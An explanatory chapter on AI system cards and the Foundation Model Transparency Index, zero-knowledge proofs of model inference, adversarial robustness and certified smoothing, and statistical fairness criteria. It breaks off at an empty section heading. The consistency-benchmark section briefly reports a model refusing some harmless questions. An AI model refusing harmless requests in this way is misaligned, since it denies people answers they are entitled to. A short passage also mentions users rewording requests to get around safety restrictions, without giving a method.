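AI laboratories often publish a *system card* with a new model, reporting how they tested it for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they added. Outside researchers, journalists and regulators read these cards closely because they may have little other information about the model. The contents vary even within one company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares two OpenAI cards. The GPT-4 card described how reviewers and automated classifiers found misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. The later o3 card had much less on enforcement, mentioning, for example, that the model can refuse to generate an image.

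A *notice*, the shortest form of disclosure, informs people that they are talking to a chatbot or that a model was used in a decision about them. Some laws require it. Unlike the other documents, it is written for the person affected. An applicant who doesn't know that a model was used has no reason to ask for its model card or an explanation of its output.

### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they reveal about their *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched it in 2023 and published the third and latest edition in December 2025. That edition covers the flagship models that 13 companies had in May 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

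The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern its use after release. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers independently scored all 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond with corrections and new disclosures, which raised their scores by 9.71 points on average.

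Companies earn these points for disclosure, so a high score does not necessarily indicate good conduct. For example, a company that does not know how much energy its training used can still earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that has the figure.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The score rose in 2024 after the researchers changed their method and asked companies to submit their own reports, which companies used to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

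The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the list of companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives four newcomers low scores, with 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49. The nine companies that appeared in both years lost only five or six points on average, so about two thirds of the 17-point fall comes from the change in companies.

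The test also became harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. For example, an older indicator gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but its replacement requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained for. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, partly because their reports included private information that the researchers could not have found, and partly because secretive companies are less likely to take part.

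Still, some of the decline was real. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. But IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history, and the score of Writer, which sells to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

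Companies disclosed least about the resources behind their models, earning an average of 9.2 of the 34 points. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which makes the test results hard to trust. If the lender's 1,000 test loans had also been in its training data, the true error rate could be much higher than 8%, and nobody could tell from the model card.

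Releasing a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, does not fill these gaps. DeepSeek and Alibaba released weights and scored poorly, while Writer kept its weights private and came second. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

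### Incorrect documents and reasons for secrecy

Even a complete document can be wrong. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, point out that model cards contain only what the developer declares. Auditors may also depend on the developer's documents, which lets the developer report selectively. Independent testers avoid this problem but need access to a model and data that the developer may be unwilling to share.

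A document can also mislead without containing a false statement. The lender could fill in every field of its model card honestly and report an error rate of 8% without knowing how the model performs on the kinds of people it used to refuse. Arnold and colleagues recognised that suppliers might choose flattering tests, so they proposed standard metrics, defined precisely enough for customers to reproduce the results without paying for third-party testing. In the 2025 index, however, only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests.

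Companies give several reasons for withholding information. Google told the researchers that details of its training data could help attackers poison it, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic gave a standard reply on 27 indicators, saying the information was proprietary. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their data, and that disclosing their systems' risks could expose them to liability.

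Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing resources while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing. It put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and the companies thought to use the most computing power were also the most secretive about it. Security is a weaker argument for disclosing nothing than commercial interest is, since Google and Anthropic both disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, a subject on which secrecy might seem especially prudent.

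### Proving a fact about a secret model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from Scaramuzza and colleagues, a citizen proves that her income is below the $30,000 limit for a benefit without disclosing the income itself.

Suppose the lender wants to prove that its approved model, and not some other one, refused an application. It first publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights. This is a short string that works like a sealed envelope: it hides the weights, but the lender cannot later claim that it contained different ones. The lender then writes the model's calculation as a *circuit* C, a long sequence of additions and multiplications, and proves that it knows secret weights w for which

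C(x, w) = y

Here x is the public information, which includes the application and the commitment, and y is the refusal. The circuit also checks that w matches the commitment. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p. Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the lender proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

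The verifier can check the calculation without repeating it. The lender encodes its intermediate values as a polynomial, commits to it, and reveals its value at a few points that the verifier picks at random. Two different polynomials of degree n can agree at no more than n points. If n is a million and p is about 2⁶⁴, a false polynomial would match the correct one at a random point less than once in ten trillion tries. Random masking keeps the revealed values from exposing the weights. The lender can instead derive the points from a cryptographic hash of its commitments, which produces a proof that anyone can check later without contacting the lender.

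The same technique can support a claim in a model card. The circuit could run the model on 1,000 test loans and output only whether it made 80 errors or fewer. A regulator would learn that the claim was true of those loans but nothing about the weights. The proof would still be valid if the lender had picked easy cases, so the regulator should choose the test data after the lender has committed to its model.

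### What proofs cost

Proofs require the most computation for language models. *zkLLM*, an early system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its responses came from that model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system, which adds less computation relative to ordinary use but is not zero-knowledge.

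| System | Model | Hides the weights | Cost of proving | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | Yes | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 70 to 95 times overhead | About 18.8 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | No | 41 to 50 times the computing time of an ordinary run | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |

Pogorelec (2026) reports FlashProve's overhead in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg puts Sable's price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could be acceptable for an occasional audit but not for every message in a chat service. Sable's proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, but by default each proof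 checks only one token of a reply.

Both systems also alter the model slightly, replacing it with a version that uses only whole numbers, because the rounded decimal arithmetic in ordinary language models can give different results on different computer setups. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to run this version for its customers and document its accuracy separately.

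*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster check, in which the provider commits to every intermediate value and the customer inspects a sample. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and verifying takes about 12. But the customer sees some of the weights, and a sample can miss an error. A proof for a loan model that uses a dozen features should take far less computation than one for any of these language models. Solberg reports that another system, zkGPT, took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

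Most research on these proofs concerns the use of a finished model. Scaramuzza and colleagues found much less on data preparation and training, which are also the stages companies disclose least about. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof of training for language models. With a 512-token challenge, proving took 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. A lender could use such a proof to show that it trained its model on the records it had committed to, but an auditor would still have to check whether those records were accurate.

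## Robustness: keeping performance when inputs change

An 8% error rate on a model card describes how a model performed on one set of test loans. Robustness means performing as well on inputs that differ from those, and it has three requirements that need separate tests. The model's answer should stay the same when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. Its performance should hold up under distribution shift, such as when a recession changes who applies for loans and who repays them. A model that answers questions should also get a question right on every try, however the user words it.

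### Small deliberate changes

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as an image of a panda that a model labelled a gibbon. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the example of a small sticker that makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Formally, a model f is robust at an input x, within distance ε, if

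f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Image benchmarks often measure it as the largest change to any single pixel. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 levels. Another measure, L2 distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. To measure a change to a loan application, someone first has to decide how £1,000 of income compares with one missed payment.

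A model that refuses every applicant satisfies this definition, so researchers report *robust accuracy*, the share of test cases that a model gets right both with and without an attack.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. *Adversarial training* looks for the model with the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered each example as harmfully as the rules allow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as

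min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss and y for the correct answer. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which is to find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the learner's problem, which is to choose weights that keep even that loss low.

The software starts from a random point near the original image. It then computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, moves every pixel a small step that way, and brings any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit. After repeating these three steps several times, it trains the model on the altered image with the original label.

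If the highest loss that any allowed change to an input can cause is low, no allowed attack on that input can succeed. But the step-by-step search may miss that maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that similar attacks will not do much better, though the search may have missed a rare, more harmful change. Their model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

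### Randomised smoothing

Another method, *randomised smoothing*, produces a proof for each prediction. It builds a new model g from any model f. Given an image, the software makes many copies, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and runs f on all of them. The answer f gives most often becomes g's answer.

Earlier researchers had introduced the method with looser guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer of g cannot change within an L2 distance of

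R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

pA is the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Then

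R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with this budget cannot change g's answer, whether by shifting one pixel by 163 of its 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

The proof works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. The share of votes for the winning answer can therefore fall only so far. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible f has a straight boundary between its two answers, at right angles to the attacker's change. For that f, the winner's share after a change of size ‖δ‖ is

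Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of size 0.3 could reduce the winner's share from 90% to 75%. A change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, and beyond that another answer could win. Proving a radius larger than R requires knowing more about f than its vote shares, because for any change larger than R, some model with the same shares would give a different answer.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so the software estimates it. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the winning answer, the 99% confidence lower bound on pA is about 0.876. Using that bound, and assigning all the remaining probability to the runner-up, reduces the certified radius to about 0.58. The certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, and every certified prediction requires many runs of the model.

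More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify. In 2019, on the ImageNet collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of images correctly with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, they classified 44% correctly and certified 12% at a radius of 3.

### Certificates and failed attacks

A model that passes a robustness test has withstood only the attacks the testers ran, and a better attack may still succeed. The public leaderboard RobustBench starts with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if other attacks reduce its accuracy further. One model's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added attacks prepared on a related model. Another's fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

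A certificate covers every change within the radius, including changes from attacks nobody has invented yet. But it applies only to one input and one measure of distance. A sticker changes a patch of pixels drastically, so it would usually exceed a radius of 0.64. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

An input can be robust even if it has no certificate. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared certified accuracy with the results of actual attacks on network intrusion detectors. Measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap came from conservative certificates, which used only 200 noisy samples. The attacks were also fairly weak because the researchers had designed them against a different model. Stronger attacks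 would probably have narrowed the gap.

Proven and measured robust accuracy can be very close. RobustBench lists one model, trained specifically to make proofs possible, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For a user choosing between models, its nearly exact guarantee may be less useful than strong test results for a much more accurate model.

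### Current standings for image models

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. A model with ordinary training scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The leaderboard has separate tables for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the figures for the top ImageNet model.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Source |
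|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The ImageNet figure may be too high. It comes from AutoAttack alone, and the model uses MeanSparse, a technique that adds an operation to an already trained model. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but lost first place when evaluators adapted the attack to the technique and its score fell to 73.10%.

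These standings are also old. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same CIFAR-10 model in first place. The table therefore shows only the best results submitted to this benchmark, and better models may exist elsewhere.

A score of 100% may not be possible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading CIFAR-10 model, reports that gains from larger models and more data level off below perfect accuracy. People also failed to identify many of the altered images that the model got wrong, so some changes within the limit apparently make an image unrecognisable. A model should not be expected to keep its original answer for such images, and a better benchmark would check that people can still identify each altered image.

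### Distribution shift

A recession can change applicants' incomes by much more than any ε. It can also change the correct decision, since someone with the same income and debts may become less likely to repay. A model that kept approving the same people would be stable but increasingly inaccurate. To assess robustness to distribution shift, the lender therefore has to measure whether the model's risk stays low.

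Hornischer cites a general definition of robustness by Freiesleben and Grote. Under this definition, anyone who claims that a loan model is robust has to specify what should stay stable, such as the model's accuracy, and what is allowed to change, such as the population of applicants.

The inputs a model receives in use can differ from its training data for several reasons. A model trained on patients from a few hospitals may be used at many others, and images may come from places with different lighting. Loan applicants may change their behaviour in response to the model. If people learn that a high bank balance helps, some may borrow money for a month to raise theirs, and the balance will then be a worse guide to repayment. A model may also fail on new inputs because it has learned a shortcut. Hornischer gives the example of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and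 fails when a cow stands somewhere else.

Equipment failures and inconsistent records can also reduce a model's performance. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, describe a model that identifies a person's activity from two motion sensors. Its accuracy can drop sharply if one sensor is switched off to save power. Developers can train a second model to reconstruct the missing readings, but only if they anticipate the failure. In one of their studies, Mamun and colleagues also found inconsistent records, with some participants labelling an activity "typing" and others labelling it "studying".

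The lender needs data from after a shift to measure its effect. If the model is wrong about 130 of 1,000 recent loans, its estimated risk has risen from 8% to 13%. But it may take years to learn who repaid. In the meantime, the lender can check whether applicants' incomes and debts differ from those in the training data. This would reveal a change in who applies, but not a change in how likely similar people are to repay.

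### Rewordings and repeated tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often this happens on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark, from researchers at Google, has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

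The researchers asked each question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them picked at random would all be right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. They multiplied this figure across the four questions in a family to get the chance that all 16 answers would be right. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and misses the fourth once in six tries. Its ordinary accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. But the fourth question scores only 5/15, so the family's score is 33%.

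On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 had to be right, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking several times and taking the most common answer could fix many of the occasional errors, but not the errors on questions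 the model always gets wrong.

Rewording a question can expose these persistent errors. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family of four questions, it usually erred on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A developer who tested only the original question could easily have missed the problem.

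Misread images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to correct them. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A lender that uses a model to read scanned payslips should therefore test that step separately.

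These scores probably understate how reliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed. The results also don't show that people are more consistent than the models. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' accuracy on a single try, and nobody tested them on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. The benchmark does show that a single-try score is a poor guide for a task in which one error spoils the result.

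Some users word requests to get around a language model's safety restrictions. Resisting such requests is a form of adversarial robustness, but there is no agreed measure of the distance between two texts, as there is for pixels. Hornischer suggests counting prompts as similar if they are synonymous.

### Can a model be robust everywhere?

A regulator might ask for a loan model to be robust at every input, so that whenever it approves someone, it also approves everyone sufficiently similar. Hornischer proves that this demand is much stronger than it looks.

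Suppose the regulator requires the model to make the same decision for similar applicants, and counts two applicants as similar if they differ only in income, by £100 or less. If the model approves someone who earns £45,000, it must also approve an otherwise identical applicant who earns £44,900, then one who earns £44,800, and after 150 steps one who earns £30,000. The model can meet the requirement only by approving everyone along this chain or rejecting them all.

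Hornischer also has a more general theorem, which does not require a chain or any particular measure of similarity. It starts from four principles that seem reasonable:

- Factivity: if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it does show that behaviour.
- Robustness: every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- Countermodels: if a model lacks a trustworthy behaviour on some input, there is an input on which it robustly lacks it.
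- Moore-closure: if approving applicants is trustworthy, so is the combined behaviour "approves, or robustly refuses", which means that no small change can trick the model into an approval.

If the model refuses an applicant but would approve them after a small change, it lacks the combined behaviour on that applicant. By the countermodels principle, there must then be someone on whom it robustly lacks that behaviour. The model would have to refuse that person and everyone similar, yet approve someone similar, which is impossible. So no refused applicant can be a small change away from approval. The robustness principle already rules out approved applicants who are a small change away from refusal, so the model can have no borderline cases.

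Hornischer considers three ways to define robustness in response. Using a fixed ε for all inputs satisfies all four principles and so leads to the absurd result. Letting ε vary between inputs avoids that result by giving up the countermodels principle, but then almost any neural network qualifies as robust, because ε can be vanishingly small. His third, more promising option counts a behaviour as robust if it is sufficiently probable among nearby inputs, for instance more than 70% likely. This can also avoid the absurd result by giving up one of the principles.

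The probabilistic definition is close to randomised smoothing, where pA is such a probability. On its own, though, it gives weak protection against an attacker, because if 30% of nearby inputs get a different answer, the attacker will look for one of them. Smoothing protects against this because g returns the winner of a vote, so the attacker has to change the result of the vote.

The proof is sound, and the chain is realistic for loans because incomes vary in small steps. It is less realistic for road signs, because there may be no series of realistic photographs that turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign through tiny changes. If the two kinds of image form separate clusters, which Hornischer accepts can happen, robustness everywhere is harmless.

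The theorem also concerns an all-or-nothing requirement. A smoothed model's certified radius shrinks to zero as the vote approaches a tie, so the model has borderline cases. Benchmarks measure the share of inputs on which a model withstands attack, and the proof allows that share to be high. Hornischer leaves open whether measuring degrees of robustness would give more positive results.

A lender can also ask for a slightly weaker form of robustness. Suppose its model approves applicants who earn at least £40,000, refuses those who earn less than £38,000, and refers everyone in between to staff. A £100 change in income can still move someone from approval to human review, but no change of £2,000 or less can turn an approval into a refusal. The model still makes useful distinctions between applicants.

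## Fairness: comparing how a model treats groups and individuals

A loan model can give stable answers and still approve far fewer people from one group than from another. Whether that is unfair depends on which quantity should be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed several, and a model usually cannot equalise all of them.

### Five criteria

Suppose groups A and B each contain 500 loan applicants. In group A 300 would repay, and in group B 200 would. A model makes these decisions:

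| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 270 | 180 |
| Would repay, refused | 30 | 20 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, refused | 160 | 240 |

In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the model approves them.

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

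P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity rests on the moral idea that groups should share opportunities in proportion to their numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify when predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The example model fails the criterion because its approval rates for the two groups are 62% and 48%. A lender can check demographic parity without knowing who would repay, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. But because the criterion ignores who would repay, it cannot expose a lender that chooses carefully in group A and at random in group B.

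Dividing 48% by 62% gives 0.77, which fails the *four-fifths rule*. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Its guidelines cover employment, not lending. Under them, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if it is based on small numbers.

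The rule's legal standing in the United States has weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unlawful, and the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them went to the White House for review. In lending, a federal credit rule dropped its test for unintended disparities on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that lenders can still be liable for such disparities under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

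*Equalised odds* requires equal approval rates among people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 0 and y = 1

The example model meets this criterion because, in both groups, it approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) describes the moral idea as horizontal equity, which means that people who are alike in the respect that matters for the decision should get the same treatment, whatever their group. Unlike demographic parity, this criterion needs reliable data on outcomes.

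*Predictive parity* requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Under this criterion, a decision should rest on equally strong grounds in both groups. The example model fails because 87% of approved applicants repay in group A and 75% in group B. A lender that noticed this difference might charge approved applicants from group B more.

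*Calibration within groups* applies to models that give a score S, such as an estimated probability of repayment. It requires that

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s for every score s

If a score is calibrated, 80% of the people who score 0.8 should repay in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, argue that without calibration a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.7, and the approved applicants mostly score 0.9 in group A but 0.75 in group B, the two groups will repay at different rates even though every score is accurate.

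*Individual fairness*, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) credits to Dwork and colleagues (2012), compares people directly. Similar individuals should receive similar predictions:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

In this formula, f(x) is an applicant's score and d measures how different two applicants are. The formula expresses the old moral idea of treating like cases alike. It resembles the definition of robustness, but it allows the score to change slightly with each £100 of income, so a lender need not treat everyone along a chain of similar applicants identically. Choosing d is difficult because someone has to decide, for example, whether a gap in employment to raise a child makes an applicant different from an otherwise similar one who kept working. The counts in the table cannot show whether the example model is individually fair, because they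 leave out everything else about the applicants.

### The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility result

The conflict between these criteria became widely known through COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Among those who reoffended, Black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to be labelled low risk. Because these error rates differed by race, COMPAS violated equalised odds.

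Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity because defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Flores and colleagues argued that calibration was the right test and showed that COMPAS passed it. Chouldechova then analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and confirmed both sides' figures. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at high-risk cutoffs of 4 or more on its ten-point scale, but its error rates differed by race across the range of cutoffs. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low, but a large imbalance in error rates remained at a cutoff of 7.

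Chouldechova explained the pattern with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. In terms of loans, let p be the share of a group that would repay. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those people whom the model refuses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters whom it approves. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay. Out of N applicants, the model approves (1 − FNR)pN who repay and FPR(1 − p)N who default. Dividing the approved defaulters by the approved repayers gives

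(1 − PPV) / PPV = FPR(1 − p) / [(1 − FNR)p]

which rearranges to

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1.5 × 0.148 × 0.9 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.667 × 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.2. The repayment rates fix the first factor at 1.5 and 0.667, so the error rates can match only if the PPVs differ. If the lender required a PPV of 87% in both groups and still approved 90% of repayers in each, the false positive rate in group B would be 0.667 × 0.148 × 0.9, or about 9%, against 20% in group A. A model that approves at least some repayers can therefore satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity only if the two groups repay at the same rate or it never approves a defaulter.

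Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a simpler reason. If a model approves a share t of repayers and a share f of defaulters in both groups, the gap in approval rates is

(t − f)(p_A − p_B) = (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.14

If repayment rates differ, the gap closes only when t equals f, so the model approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible in this way.

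Kleinberg and colleagues reached a matching result for scores at about the same time. They asked for calibration within groups, and for the groups to have equal average scores both among people who would repay and among people who would default. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal repayment rates. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human loan officer.

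In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups, the identity would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk label adds to the penalty, the average penalties for people who do not reoffend differ between the groups by the added penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months and the rates differed by 20 percentage points, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate would serve 2.4 more months on average than those in the other group.

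### How much room the result leaves

The theorem concerns exact equality, which few regulators would demand. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small gaps and found many models that approximately satisfied the conflicting metrics. But Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the groups' repayment rates are close to equal. How much it helps to allow small gaps therefore depends on the data.

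Elzayn and Goldin show how much unfairness has to remain. For a model whose scores are accurate over the whole population,

imbalance between groups + miscalibration within groups = MSE × [P(A | repays) − P(A | defaults)]

Imbalance is the difference in average scores between groups among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference in average outcomes between groups among people with the same score. Both are weighted averages. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. In the loan example, 82% of approved applicants and 11% of refused applicants would repay, and using these rates as scores gives an MSE of 0.126. Group A contains 60% of the repayers and 40% of the defaulters, a difference of 0.2, so imbalance and miscalibration total 0.126 × 0.2, or about 0.025. All of this is miscalibration because equalised odds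 holds.

A more accurate model would shrink the total, so improving accuracy can also improve fairness. But the total can mislead, because unfairness towards one group can cancel out unfairness towards the other. It also leaves out demographic parity, which greater accuracy does not necessarily improve.

The result is weaker still for outcomes that are not yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin show that a model predicting what share of a loan someone will repay can satisfy both calibration and balance, even when its predictions are imperfect and the groups repay different amounts. Their example requires group membership to be related to repayment only through the feature the model uses, which a lender could rarely assume.

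Another way to choose a fairness criterion is to consider the harm a mistake would cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. For loans, there is a good case for prioritizing equal false negative rates, since a wrongful refusal harms someone who has done nothing to deserve it. But a default can harm the borrower as well as the lender, so false positive rates matter too.

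### Correcting a model before, during and after training

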